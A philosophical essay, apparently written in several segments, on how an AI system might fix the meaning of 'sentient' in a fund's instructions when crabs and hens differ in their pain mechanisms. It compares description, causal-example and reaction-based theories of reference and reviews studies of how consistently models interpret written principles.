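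Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains the method with a detective story. A detective gives a long account in which X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, Y set a time bomb in the attic at 11:17, and so on. The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z, but they can follow because they understand all the other words. Suppose they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people. The story and the facts together imply that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard, so nobody has to decide this.

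The same steps work for "sentience". We collect the accepted statements that contain the word and join them into one long sentence, T[sentience]. Then we replace the word with a variable wherever it occurs, which gives T[*x*]. The definition is

sentience = ι*x* T[*x*]

Here T is everything people accept about sentience, and the brackets mark the places where the word stood. The variable *x* is a blank that any property might fill. The Greek letter iota, ι, means "the one and only thing such that". So sentience is the one and only property that makes all the statements true. There is such a property only if

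∃*y* ∀*x* (T[*x*] ↔ *x* = *y*)

In words, there is (∃) some *y* such that, for every (∀) *x*, *x* makes the statements true if and only if (↔) *x* is *y*. This is false if nothing makes the statements true, or if more than one thing does.

The other words in T, such as "injury" and "avoid", must already have a meaning. If several words are unclear at once, as "suffering" and "sentient" may be in the fund's instructions, each gets its own variable and we look for a set of properties that fits them jointly. If no set fits, none of the words refers to anything.

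The main attraction for the fund is that the donors would have answered the question about crabs without ever thinking of it. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, points out that this kind of definition determines what a word would name in every possible situation. The system would learn from scientists which mechanism fits T and deduce the rest. Even if the word turned out to name nothing, the instructions would still make sense. Lewis compares the terms of a failed theory to "Santa Claus", which is meaningful although it names nobody.

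Few large bodies of belief are wholly true, so Lewis allows names to refer to things that fit their descriptions imperfectly. If Y really went to the attic at 11:37, the detective's story is true of no one, but it would be silly to conclude that there was no Y. The names refer to the people who come closest to fitting the story, provided that one set of people is closest and fits well enough. For words like "pain", Lewis proposed that the thing named need only fit most of the platitudes people share about it.

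Lewis later decided that collecting platitudes was not so simple. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), he compares people's understanding of minds to their knowledge of grammar, which they use all the time but mostly cannot state. A questionnaire asking donors what they believe about sentience would therefore miss much of what they understand about it. The system would also have to look at how they predict and explain what animals do.

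### Scoring the two mechanisms

"Most" treats every statement as equally important. Papineau suggests giving the statements different weights and letting the word name whatever achieves a reasonably high score. Take four things the donors believe about sentience, with weights that add up to 100, and suppose that two are true of A and two of B. (The asymbolic patients are some reason to think that monitoring a sensation doesn't by itself make it bad.)

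| What sentience does | True of | Equal weights | Weights that favour inner life | Weights that favour welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an injury feel like something | B | 25 | 40 | 20 |
| Gives the animal direct knowledge of what it feels | B | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| Makes being injured bad in itself | A | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| Drives the animal to avoid injury | A | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| **Score of A** | | 50 | 40 | 70 |
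| **Score of B** | | 50 | 60 | 30 |

If 60 is near enough, the inner-life weights select B and the hens get the grant. The welfare weights select A, which makes both animals eligible, and the crab project wins because it reaches more animals. If the threshold is 65, the inner-life weights select nothing, while A still passes on the welfare weights. At 75, nothing passes on any of the three weightings. With equal weights, A and B tie, and neither fits "most" of the statements if "most" means more than half. Donors who accept the same four statements and the same science can therefore fund the hens, fund the crabs, or conclude that no animals are sentient.

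Scientists alone can't fill in the second column, either. They can show that A drives avoidance, but higher-order theorists and their opponents disagree about whether an injury feels like anything to an animal that has only A. If it does, A's scores rise to 75, 80 and 90, and A wins on every set of weights. If it doesn't, and we also hold that an injury can't be bad for an animal that feels nothing, A loses the third row, and B wins on the first two sets of weights and ties on the last.

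The combination of A and B is an awkward third candidate. All four statements are true of the pair, so it would score 100 whatever the weights, and the hens would win. But the donors believed that one thing did all four jobs, and in the grant case two separate mechanisms split them. Papineau's restriction to natural properties probably excludes the pair. A defender of the hens could fairly object, because the pair is much less contrived than most of what the restriction is meant to exclude.

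### When two things fit equally well

In 1970 Lewis held that if two things fit a theory equally well, its terms name nothing. Such a term would be like "the moon of Mars", which fails to name anything because Mars has two moons. Rudolf Carnap's earlier treatment implied that the terms name one of the two things, without settling which, but Lewis saw only arbitrary ways to choose. He argued that someone who introduces a name implies that there is exactly one thing to be named, and that scientists can reasonably hope for theories that only one thing fits.

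This result is bad for the fund. With equal weights, A and B tie, so "sentient" names nothing and neither project qualifies, even though hens have everything anyone has associated with sentience. Lewis proposed testing his view by finding out what people would say if they learned that two things fit a theory. He is right if they would call the theory false, and Carnap is right if they would call it true. Donors who learned about A and B would be very unlikely to say that their beliefs about sentience had been false and that no animal had it.

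Lewis later gave up the 1970 answer. In *Reduction of Mind* he leans towards saying that when a name has two equally good candidates, what it refers to is ambiguous, an idea he credits to Field. On that view, the fund can again treat hens as clearly sentient, while the question of crabs remains unsettled.

Another part of Lewis's view could support counting crabs as sentient. He allows a word to name different states in different species, so that human pain might be one thing and Martian pain another. The system would then look for the state that best fits the description in each species. In crabs, A has no rival, so it is sentience if a score of 50 is near enough. In hens, A and B tie. Lewis's 1970 answer would then make crabs sentient and hens not, which is absurd, while his later answer would make both sentient. But whether crabs count depends entirely on the threshold, and a donor who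 required a score of 60 would still exclude them.

### Ignorance, error and the choice of beliefs

Kripke and Putnam argued against description theories on the grounds that people can refer to a thing while knowing almost nothing about it, or while being wrong about it. Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* gives their example of gold. If gold turned out to be green, the people who called it a yellow metal would still have been talking about gold. If the donors are as badly wrong about sentience, a system that looks for the best fit to their beliefs may find something other than sentience.

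Lewis can partly reply that a near-fit is enough, and that the description comes from what a whole community believes, so one person's ignorance doesn't matter. Neither point helps if everyone is badly wrong. A better reply is to include the word's history in the description. *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms* gives the example that Aristotle "stands at the causal origin of our use of the name". Similarly, the donors' theory could include the statement that sentience is whatever it was in dogs and people that gave rise to the word. This answers the objection, but if that statement has enough weight to override all the others, the description reading becomes the example reading.

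The objection that nothing settles which beliefs define a term is harder to answer. Papineau imagines sorting beliefs into those that definitely help define the word, those that definitely don't, and those that perhaps do. The uncertainty is harmless if exactly one thing fits the definite beliefs and it also fits the "perhaps" ones. The grant case doesn't meet this condition. Suppose that making an injury feel like something is definitely part of the definition and the other three statements are perhaps part of it. According to the table, only B fits the first statement, but neither mechanism fits all four, so it is indeterminate whether "sentience" refers to B or to nothing.

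Papineau suggests finding out whether a community treats a belief as part of a concept's definition by asking people what they would say if the belief turned out to be false. The fund's system could ask donors whether they would still call any animal sentient if nothing that produced feelings also drove avoidance. If they firmly said no, the link between feelings and avoidance would be part of their definition, but if they hesitated, as many probably would, it would be one of the "perhaps" beliefs.

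Scientists have followed no obvious principle in resolving such cases. People once thought of both caloric (the supposed substance of heat) and electricity as fluids that flowed between bodies. Physicists later rejected both ideas, but we now say that electricity exists and caloric doesn't. Papineau suspects that scientists keep a tradition's words when they want to continue it, and say the old thing never existed when they want to break with it. He finds this harmless because it affects only the choice of words. It wouldn't be harmless for the fund, because the crabs' grant could depend on how the discoverers of A and B wanted to present themselves.

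A related worry is how much the theory should include. Lewis noted in 1970 that adding statements to a theory makes it less likely that two things fit it and more likely that nothing does. Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, finds the same problem in the history of science, where full descriptions leave past terms without referents and minimal ones fit things with incompatible properties. If the donors' theory were only that sentience is something inside animals that affects their behaviour, no discovery about animals could leave the word without a referent, but hunger and body temperature would fit the theory too.

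Lewis advises settling for a good enough fit and accepting that "good enough" is vague. For example, he thinks it is indeterminate whether "dephlogisticated air", Joseph Priestley's name for a gas he had isolated, refers to oxygen or to nothing. A fund can't leave such a question open the way a philosopher can, because it has to decide whether to pay for the crab project.

### Adding a cause to the description

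Several philosophers try to avoid both extremes by requiring a causal connection as well as a fit. Hao starts from a formula that Stathis Psillos proposed in 2012. A term refers to *x* if and only if

*x* causes phenomena φ, and D(*x*)

where D describes how *x* is supposed to cause them. Oxygen plays a part in burning, but not by escaping from whatever burns, so "phlogiston" doesn't refer to it.

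Psillos's formula leaves open how detailed D should be. Hao proposes including the conditions under which people observed the effects, down to instructions for producing them. In 1774, Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas that was much better than common air for breathing and burning. His explanation, that the gas contained no phlogiston, was wrong. But anyone who follows his recipe today gets oxygen, with the effects he reported, so Hao concludes that Priestley referred to oxygen. Hao's conclusion is more definite and more convincing than Lewis's verdict on the same gas.

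Hao also argues that these conditions help fix what a word refers to without becoming part of its meaning. If the first cloud chambers (devices that make the tracks of particles visible) had all stood in the northern hemisphere, "electron" would still apply to electrons in the south. By the same reasoning, the donors could have learned "sentient" entirely from mammals without restricting it to mammals. This is a natural extension of Hao's argument, which concerns only unobservable entities in scientific theories.

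The hybrid still doesn't choose between A and B. Hao requires the description to single out one kind under the original conditions, but both mechanisms are running in a dog. If the phenomena to be explained are nursing a wound and avoiding what caused it, their cause is A, but if they include attending to a pain, B is an equally good candidate. Rivat makes a similar complaint about Psillos. Galileo used "heaviness" for whatever makes things fall, and candidates for its referent include a property of the falling bodies, a force between masses and the curvature of space-time. So the system no longer has to weight the donors' beliefs, but it has to decide which phenomena the donors were trying to explain.

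### Written principles for AI systems

An AI model has to make choices like these whenever it applies a written rule, even without a scientific discovery. In constitutional AI, a training method developed at Anthropic, a model criticises and compares responses against written principles, and developers train on its judgements. The model's interpretation of "harmful" therefore becomes part of the system they are building.

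*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) measured how far such readings diverge. Five openly available models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases. For two of those, one about equal rights and the other about desiring only humanity's benefit, the share was more than 85%. The models saw the same rules and conversations, so their judgments could differ only because of how they read a rule or how competently they applied it.

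He and colleagues then tried two remedies from law, and measured disagreement as entropy,

D = −Σ P(*y*) log₂ P(*y*)

where P(*y*) is the share of judges who reach verdict *y*. Unanimity gives 0 and an even split gives 1. The first remedy was to tell all five models to follow the same one of twelve interpretive strategies, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. They tested this on the five rules with the most disagreement, and giving no strategy produced the highest or nearly the highest entropy on each. Some rules responded to many strategies, while the one about humanity's benefit responded to only a few.

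The second remedy, rewriting the rules, produced large reductions. A rule that a response must "minimize overall threats to humanity" fell from 0.413 to 0.033 when it was changed to a rule to prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm. But the judges here were one model following twelve strategies in turn, so the result doesn't show that different models would agree.

Rewriting can also change what a rule requires. One original rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, while the revision required it not to "promote or condone" them. This change lowered the entropy from 0.265 to 0.027. A response that never mentions torture satisfies the revision but arguably not the original, though most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial shift in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements may still depart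 from what the rule's author intended. If the fund defined "sentient" as "having a backbone", for example, every judge would agree to exclude crabs, even if the donors had meant to include them.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that pitted one value against another, and twelve leading models diverged substantially on over 70,000 of them. Much of the divergence concerns priorities rather than meanings, and the models came from four companies with different rules. A smaller part of the study is closer to the fund's problem. Three models each received OpenAI's full published specification and judged 5,000 responses by OpenAI models. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5% and o3 to 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5%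 to 76.8% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa for the three judges was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and traced most of them to different interpretations. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 rated this acceptable because nothing in the curriculum was false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation of the factual accuracy requirement because it left out well-established theories. People believe that accuracy excludes both falsehoods and misleading omissions, and the two models weighted these beliefs differently. Zhang and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, more examples and explicit treatment of borderline cases, but did not test whether these would help.

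Models diverge partly because each one is inconsistent. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports that different models applying the same principle agreed 72.2% of the time on which of two responses it favoured, but a single model agreed with itself only 80.5% of the time when run again. The 8.3-point gap between those figures is a better guide to how far the models' readings differ than the 72.2% figure alone.

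*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined the disagreements that remained between models under long, detailed definitions and found that most were genuinely ambiguous. The models cited different but real provisions from the same document, and a human adjudicator could decide only by relying on a prior view of how suspicious to be of the user. A model given a longer description has more statements to fit and still has to weigh them against each other.

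*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests combining written principles with worked examples. How much this would help the fund depends heavily on the example chosen. An example about hens would fit A and B equally well. An example about crabs would have settled the grant, but the donors would have had to think of including it before anyone knew that crabs raised a question.

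## Following the paradigm examples

A donor might object that her beliefs about sentience don't determine which creatures she meant the fund to help. She had a dog, and she wanted the fund to help any creature that can suffer as her dog could. On the example reading she is right, even if much of what she believed about dogs was false. This reading is based on the causal-historical theory of reference, which Kripke and Putnam developed around 1970 as an alternative to description theories.

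### How samples give a word its reference

The theory starts with somebody attaching a word to samples. In *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, Kripke imagines people introducing "gold" as the name of the substance that makes up the items in front of them, or "almost all of them". The qualification allows for a few pieces of fool's gold, which people can throw out later. Other speakers then pick up the word and pass it on, so someone who has never seen gold can still talk about it, because a chain of speakers connects her use of the word to the samples. The word applies to everything that shares the samples' underlying nature, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is.

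Beliefs about gold play little part in this. Kripke expects that if gold turned out not to be yellow, newspapers would report its real colour, not that there is no gold. Iron pyrites, or fool's gold, fits the usual beliefs about gold but is a different substance.

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that its lakes and rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. An Earth speaker called Oscar and his double on Twin Earth could therefore have had exactly the same thoughts about what they called "water". Putnam holds that Oscar's word nevertheless referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. If Oscar had called a glass of XYZ "water", he would have been wrong, although scientists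 would not have discovered the mistake for about fifty years.

Putnam's account of the word comes to this:

*x* is water if and only if *x* is the same liquid as the stuff around here that we call "water"

Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question, and Putnam explains sameness as sharing the important physical properties. A parallel condition for the fund would be:

Something is sentient if and only if it is the same, in the important respects, as the people, dogs and cows we call "sentient".

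Chemists can say which properties of water are important, because its molecular structure explains most of its other properties. It is much less clear who could say which properties of sentience are important.

### Correcting the donor without changing the subject

Putnam observes that most people who wear a gold wedding ring want it to be gold and not just look like gold, but they leave the testing to experts. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. The fund's donors similarly want to relieve suffering and not just the appearance of it, but most of them couldn't say how to tell the difference in an unfamiliar animal.

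The main attraction of the example reading is that it lets an AI system reject a person's false belief about a value concept and still pursue what she asked for. Suppose a donor believes that animals in pain always cry out. An injured rabbit may stay silent, but it has the same mechanisms as a dog, so the system can count it as sentient and tell the donor that she was mistaken. A toy dog that whimpers when dropped fits her belief but isn't sentient, just as fool's gold looks like gold but isn't. A system that followed her description instead of her examples would have to weigh the belief about crying out against her other beliefs. Kripke similarly says that when science discovers the nature of a kind, the meaning of its name doesn't change, because people were open to such discoveries from the start.

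But Kripke did not think that pain works like gold. He held that anything that feels like pain is pain, whereas something can look like gold and be another substance. If he is right, facts about the underlying mechanism can't show that a feeling of pain isn't pain. The system should then ask whether an injury feels bad to a crab, and count the crab if it does, whatever mechanisms the crab has. But it can't apply this test until scientists settle whether A alone produces any feeling.

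Twin Earth also raises a difficulty for values that it doesn't raise for water. Imagine that the dogs there yelp, limp and nurse their wounds as ours do, but because of some third mechanism that no Earth animal has. By the reasoning about XYZ, they would not be sentient in the donors' sense, and the fund would have no reason to help them. Denying that XYZ is water costs nobody anything, but denying that these dogs suffer seems callous. (Philosophers have used a moral version of Twin Earth to argue that moral words don't work like "water" at all.)

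A defender can reply that "the same kind" need not mean the same mechanism. Martí points out in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms* that the theory of Kripke and Putnam doesn't require a hidden essence. New cases have to resemble the samples, but they could do so in function or even in appearance. The Twin Earth dogs can then count as dogs after all. But someone has to decide which resemblance counts, because the samples resemble one another in many ways.

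### Schwitzgebel's definition by example

Schwitzgebel's *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* is the most careful attempt to define consciousness from samples. He was answering Frankish and wanted a definition that didn't assume consciousness is private, indescribable or beyond physical explanation. His positive examples include seeing a page, feeling a headache, humming a tune in one's head, sudden fear on the road, and dreams. His negative examples include growing fingernails, absorbing fats in the gut, having a standing intention to stop for lunch, and processing a picture shown too briefly to be seen. He defines phenomenal consciousness as the most obvious feature, to ordinary psychological common sense, that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack.

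Defining a concept by example works only if one obvious category fits the examples. Schwitzgebel imagines teaching his eight-year-old daughter the word "rectangle" by drawing rectangles on the left of an envelope and other shapes on the right, all in blue ink. She could conclude that rectangles have to be blue or on the left, but children don't normally think that way. The definition would fail if the examples had nothing important in common, or if two categories were equally obvious.

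Frankish accepted the result as a neutral description of what theories of consciousness have to explain, but thought it too thin to be what he denies. Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, concludes that the two camps disagree fundamentally about terminology, since they use "phenomenal consciousness" in different senses. If so, agreeing on examples would at least give them a common subject.

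Schwitzgebel concedes that his examples may fit more than one fairly natural concept. For instance, if people have experiences they aren't attending to, both consciousness and consciousness-with-attention match the list. He means the concept that leaves such questions open. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), he discusses a case closer to the fund's, "luminosity", the idea that having an experience always involves being aware of it or able to know about it. He argues that the examples most naturally pick out plain consciousness rather than consciousness-with-luminosity, which has an extra, less obvious component, though he calls the argument "hardly conclusive".

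This argument applies to the grant case only if A alone already involves feeling. B could then count as the extra component, which would make crabs sentient. But if an injury feels like something only when the animal monitors its own sensations, B is part of plain consciousness. Also, neither mechanism is an obvious feature in Schwitzgebel's sense, because the donors had never heard of them.

His warning about samples applies more directly. Someone who infers that all experiences are knowable from the ones she knows about is like someone who visits a masonic lodge and concludes that everyone is a freemason. Even a feature common to every human experience might be missing in lizards or snails. The donors learned "sentient" from people and from animals that live with people. Crabs are missing from those samples because of how the donors live, so we can infer very little about crabs from their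 absence.

### Samples that fit every candidate

In the grant case, every sample has both mechanisms.

| | Has A | Has B | Has both | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, dogs and cows (positive samples) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sentient |
| Stones, daisies and clocks (negative samples) | No | No | No | Not sentient |
| Hens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sentient on every candidate |
| Crabs | Yes | No | No | Sentient only if the word stands for A |

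The samples therefore don't determine whether the concept refers to A, B or the pair. More samples of the same sort wouldn't help, because every dog has both mechanisms. Engineers face the same problem when several rules fit a system's training examples. Among actual animals, B and the pair pick out the same cases, because every animal with B also has A. They would differ only for something like a machine that monitored its own sensations but had no drive to end injury.

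A few unusual samples might not settle the matter either. Suppose the donors learned the word from 95 mammals and five goldfish. All hundred have A, but only the mammals have B. If 95 counts as "almost all", the word could still stand for B, and the goldfish would be mistaken samples, like fool's gold among samples of gold. Kripke's qualification lets the theory tolerate such mistakes, but it also makes the samples less decisive.

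Kripke and Putnam both recognised that the samples may not belong to a single kind. Kripke says that if the supposition that they do proves radically wrong, "reactions can vary": people may say that there are two kinds of gold, or may stop using the word. Putnam says that other conditions then determine what the word applies to. In a 1975 passage that Martí quotes, Putnam says that if the liquids we call "water" had shared no important hidden structure, anything with enough of the superficial characteristics would have been water. For the fund, this would mean counting the visible signs of sentience. Crabs show some of them, and the system would again need to know how many are enough.

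*Natural kind terms again* (Raatikainen, 2021) defends the causal theory by adding two ideas to it. One is Field's partial reference, which leaves the crabs' status unsettled, as before. The other is Devitt's "multiple grounding", on which people reattach a word to the world whenever they apply it to something in front of them, so its reference can shift or become more definite over time. If donors visited the crab project and got used to calling the crabs sentient, the word might gradually come to stand for A. This is a plausible account of how words change, but an awkward guide for the fund's system, because the system could help make its own interpretation correct by describing crabs as "sentient" in its reports.

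### Saying what kind of thing the samples are

Philosophers of language call a more general version of this trouble the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". A tiger is also a cat, a mammal and an animal, so someone who points at one and says "tiger" must be naming it *as* one of these. A common solution is to let the person who introduces the word add a brief description, such as "that species".

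Kripke was wary of building such descriptions into meaning. In a note on Peter Geach, who thought naming by pointing required one, he remarks that the description could be false. Lot, for example, could have named his guests in the Bible thinking they were men when they were in fact angels. Raatikainen thinks the causal theory can accept that naming involves some description, because a general label like "species" is far from enough to identify the thing, and people who pick up the word later needn't know the label.

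For the fund, "that kind of feeling" or "that capacity to be hurt" would exclude irrelevant things that people, dogs and cows have in common, such as warm blood, but it wouldn't clearly exclude A or B. To do that, the donors would have needed a description like "whatever makes injury bad for the animal" or "whatever makes the animal aware of its injury". The donors held both of these beliefs, and the description reading had to weigh them against each other. So a description minimal enough to leave the causal theory intact can't decide the grant.

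Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher proposed a richer account in 2000, which Raatikainen considers a substantial improvement on Putnam's. On their view, people start from a range of samples, a range of foils (things that are not of the kind) and some properties that regularly go together. They then guess that one underlying property helps cause each of those properties. If the guess is right, the word refers to whatever has that underlying property. In the grant case the guess looks wrong. A causes the animal to avoid injury and B causes it to attend to its sensations, and the only thing that helps cause both behaviours may be the nerves that register damage, which nobody would call sentience. Better foils could have helped, but only if the donors had known of a creature with A but not B and had firmly classed it as not sentient.

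Some philosophers think that causation can solve the qua problem without any description. They hold that a word attaches to whichever property explains most of what people can observe in the samples. Being a cat explains more about a cat than being a mammal does, so "cat" refers to cats. But this account works badly for the fund. Being mammals explains most of the observable similarities among people, dogs and cows, so "sentient" would mean "mammal", and even the hens would lose their grant. The donors could reply that they were attending only to how the animals respond to injury, which seems true, but that reply reintroduces a description.

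### Preferring the more natural property

David Lewis suggested another way to choose among properties that fit equally well. Putnam had argued that countless bizarre interpretations could make all of a speaker's beliefs true. Lewis replied, in papers from 1983 and 1984, that more natural properties are more eligible to be what a word refers to, and that a word refers to whatever best combines naturalness with fit to how people use it. Philosophers now call this reference magnetism. The most natural properties are the fundamental ones, such as mass and charge, and other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined in terms of these.

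Since A and B fit equally well, naturalness would have to decide between them. If a full physical definition of A takes 400 pages and one of B takes 500, the pair would need about 900, so A would count as the most natural of the three. The crabs would then get the grant because their mechanism has the shorter definition. If the page counts were reversed, the hens would get it. But the length of a definition has no apparent bearing on how bad a broken leg is for a crab.

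Measuring naturalness by how much a property explains is more sensible, but it doesn't bring us much closer to what matters morally. A zoologist can infer a great deal about an animal from its having a backbone, but nobody thinks that a backbone makes suffering worse. Raatikainen observes in *Indeterminacy and reference* that ordinary words often serve interests other than scientific ones, such as those of craftsmen or cooks, and that people with these interests can classify things differently. He suggests jade as an example. Words that scientists introduce, such as "oxygen", fit the causal theory best because no other interest competes. The fund's "sentient" serves a moral interest, so a scientist's reason to prefer one boundary for the word need not be a reason for a donor to prefer it.

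The donors do have some reason to consider naturalness when it rules out contrived candidates, because a distinction that doesn't correspond to any real difference between the animals is a poor basis for treating them differently. But A and B both correspond to real differences, so this gives the donors no reason to prefer one of them.

### Leaving the decision to later experts

The system might instead defer to the people who will know most. According to temporal externalism, later events help determine what a word referred to earlier. Its supporters often discuss gold and platinum. In the eighteenth century, people identified gold partly by its dissolving only in aqua regia, a mixture of acids. Platinum has the same property, so Europeans could have decided to call it gold when they came across it in South America. Temporal externalists hold that "gold" would then have referred to both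 metals all along.

Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, combine this with a description theory. On their view, a word refers to whatever uniquely fits the central causal description given by a relevant later theory. That theory must share some of the earlier speakers' descriptions and explain the properties those speakers described. For example, Lavoisier wrongly thought that oxygen was the source of all acids. He still referred to oxygen, because modern chemists accept some of his other descriptions, such as which experiments produce the gas, and can explain why those are true. Iikawa and Sasaki prefer this to partial reference, which would imply that people in the sixteenth century referred partly to XYZ when they said "water".

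Reinikainen had objected that later speakers might merely think they had settled what earlier ones meant. Iikawa and Sasaki reply that later speakers can be wrong about this, either because their own theory is false or because they misidentify what the earlier speakers believed. That is a fair answer for oxygen, but in the grant case scientists could agree on every fact about A and B, make no mistake about the donors' beliefs, and still choose either mechanism as the one to call "sentience". One research group might keep the word for A and another for B, and then no single later theory would settle what the word refers to.

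The fund also has to pay for a project this year. If its system deferred to future scientists, it would have to predict which usage they would adopt, and might fund the hen project because researchers who study B publish more. Iikawa and Sasaki accept that reference is always provisional, since later theories are open to revision too. That is easier to accept in the history of chemistry than in a funding decision that affects crabs now.

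Deference works well for gold because the assayer and the person buying a ring care about the same thing. Scientists who name mechanisms want names that help explain behaviour, so they could have good reasons to reserve "sentience" for B without having considered whether A alone makes an injury matter. The system should believe them about which animals have which mechanism, but their choice of label gives it much less reason to fund the hens.

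### What judges should take "death" to mean

In 1985 the legal philosopher Michael Moore made a similar proposal for judges. He argued that they should read a word like "death" in a statute as referring to what death really is, even if the legislators held false beliefs about it. Suppose a law lets surgeons remove organs after death, and the legislators who passed it thought that people die as soon as their hearts stop. Rescuers pull a swimmer from icy water with no heartbeat, but doctors can still revive him. If the legislators' belief defined the word, surgeons could remove his organs. On Moore's view, the judge should say that the legislators were mistaken about death and that the swimmer is alive.

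That result is plainly right, and the example reading explains why. The main objection is that legislators use words for a purpose, which the real nature of a thing may not serve. The word "death" illustrates the problem because it turned out to cover two events. Before mechanical ventilators, when a person's heart or entire brain stopped working, the other soon stopped too, so every corpse from which people learned the word had lost both functions. Ventilators then allowed doctors to keep blood circulating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working.

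Biologists could describe such patients in detail, but a judge could not tell from the description alone whether they were dead. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating irreversible coma as death. It gave two practical reasons: the burden these patients placed on families and hospitals, and the difficulty of obtaining organs for transplants. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law drafted for American states in 1981, defines death as either the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing or the irreversible loss of all brain function.

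Moore has a partial answer, since he also wants judges to consider a statute's purpose and whether a reading would have morally acceptable results. A judge who does so can choose between two real natures that fit the old cases equally well, but the choice then depends on the statute's purpose. For the fund's system, the corresponding step would be to find out what about a suffering dog made the donors want to help.

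## Following the user's reaction

To find out what makes the donors want to help, we could show one of them an injured crab and see how she responds. On the reaction reading, crabs count as sentient because they draw the relevant concern from her, or would under stated conditions, so her response is more than evidence of what she meant by "sentient".

Philosophers call a property response-dependent if having it consists in a disposition to produce a certain response in certain beings. On one common view, for example, to be red is to look red to people with normal sight in daylight. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives a general form that comes to this:

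*x* has the property if and only if every being of sort *S* would respond to *x* in manner *R* under conditions *C*

In the fund's case, *x* is a crab, *S* covers the donors and *R* is concern. Most disputes about the reaction reading are over how to fill in *C*, but *S* also has to be chosen carefully. Vallentyne notes that if *S* can include invented beings, every property fits the form, since a thing is square if and only if a perfect detector of squares would perceive it as square. To work out how a perfect detector of sentience would respond to a crab, a system would already have to know whether crabs are sentient.

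The word "every" also allows a gap. If some donors would feel concern for crabs and others wouldn't, crabs are neither sentient nor not sentient, as under Field's rule. Vallentyne thinks a small middle category of this kind is acceptable in a theory. From here on, we assume that one donor speaks for the fund, so that we can focus on the other problems.

### Lewis's theory of value

David Lewis, whose method for defining terms underlies the description reading, also proposed the best-known theory that defines value by people's responses. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), Lewis holds that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that for Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. The ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance, in which a person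 vividly imagines what the thing would be like. "We" may cover many people or few, depending on how widely they share the disposition, and at the narrowest it covers only the speaker.

People have desires about their own desires, and these separate what they value from what moves them. A donor may cry at a cartoon about an abandoned toaster without wanting to become someone who spends money on toasters. She may also feel nothing for crabs and wish that she did.

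Lewis was defining value, and "sentient" may not work the same way. A donor could say without contradiction that crabs are sentient and that she doesn't care about them. This is hard to say on the reaction reading, which treats the word as a label for whatever she cares about. A defender of that reading has to reply that the donors put "sentient" in the instructions to mark the animals they wanted to help, so their concern is a better guide to what the word means there than to what it means in a biology lecture.

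### A film, a diagram and a report

Suppose the donor watches a short film of a crab nursing a broken leg, and wants to give the crabs the whole grant. The next day she studies a diagram of mechanism A and feels nothing. A week later she reads a full report on both mechanisms, how injured crabs behave, and what the two projects would achieve. She is moved again and wants the crabs spared, but this time she thinks a crab's injury matters about a tenth as much as a hen's.

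If the system follows her current reaction, it will fund the crabs on the first day and the hens on the second. If it follows the reaction she would have after learning the facts, it will use the report to compare the projects. With her weighting, it will fund the crab project if that spares fifty times as many animals as the hen project, but not if it spares only five times as many. A third version follows the reaction of her idealised self, who knows everything relevant and reasons and imagines better than she does.

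The donor's reaction to the report is a better guide than her other two, because she would use it to correct them. If she learned that the crab in the film was a mechanical model, she would take her concern back. The film also left out that crabs lack B, a fact she turns out to care about. The diagram contained no falsehoods, but she couldn't connect it with anything that happens to an animal, so her indifference to it shows little about what she thinks of crabs.

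The diagram also shows why information alone may not be enough, and why Lewis asked for imaginative acquaintance. But his condition is very hard to meet here. When the donor imagines having a broken leg as a crab has it, she imagines noticing the pain, because she has B, which the crab lacks, and she can't switch it off. There is something for her to imagine only if A alone produces feeling, and the scientists disagree about whether it does.

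### What the reaction reading offers

The reaction reading can give an answer even after an emptying, when a system that needs something to fit the donor's description may find no animals to help. The donor, knowing that nothing matches her idea of a felt experience, may still be unable to look at a hen with a broken leg without wanting to do something about it, and the system can act on that. If instead her concern disappears, the system has an answer too, and can stop spending. (Whether her concern *should* survive the discovery is a separate question.)

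Smith (1989), writing in the same symposium as Lewis, describes a similar fallback for the word "right". He thinks that calling an act right implies that reason requires it of everyone. If there are no such requirements, then strictly speaking every claim that an act is right is false. But Smith says people could revise the concept so that what is right depends on the dispositions of particular people.

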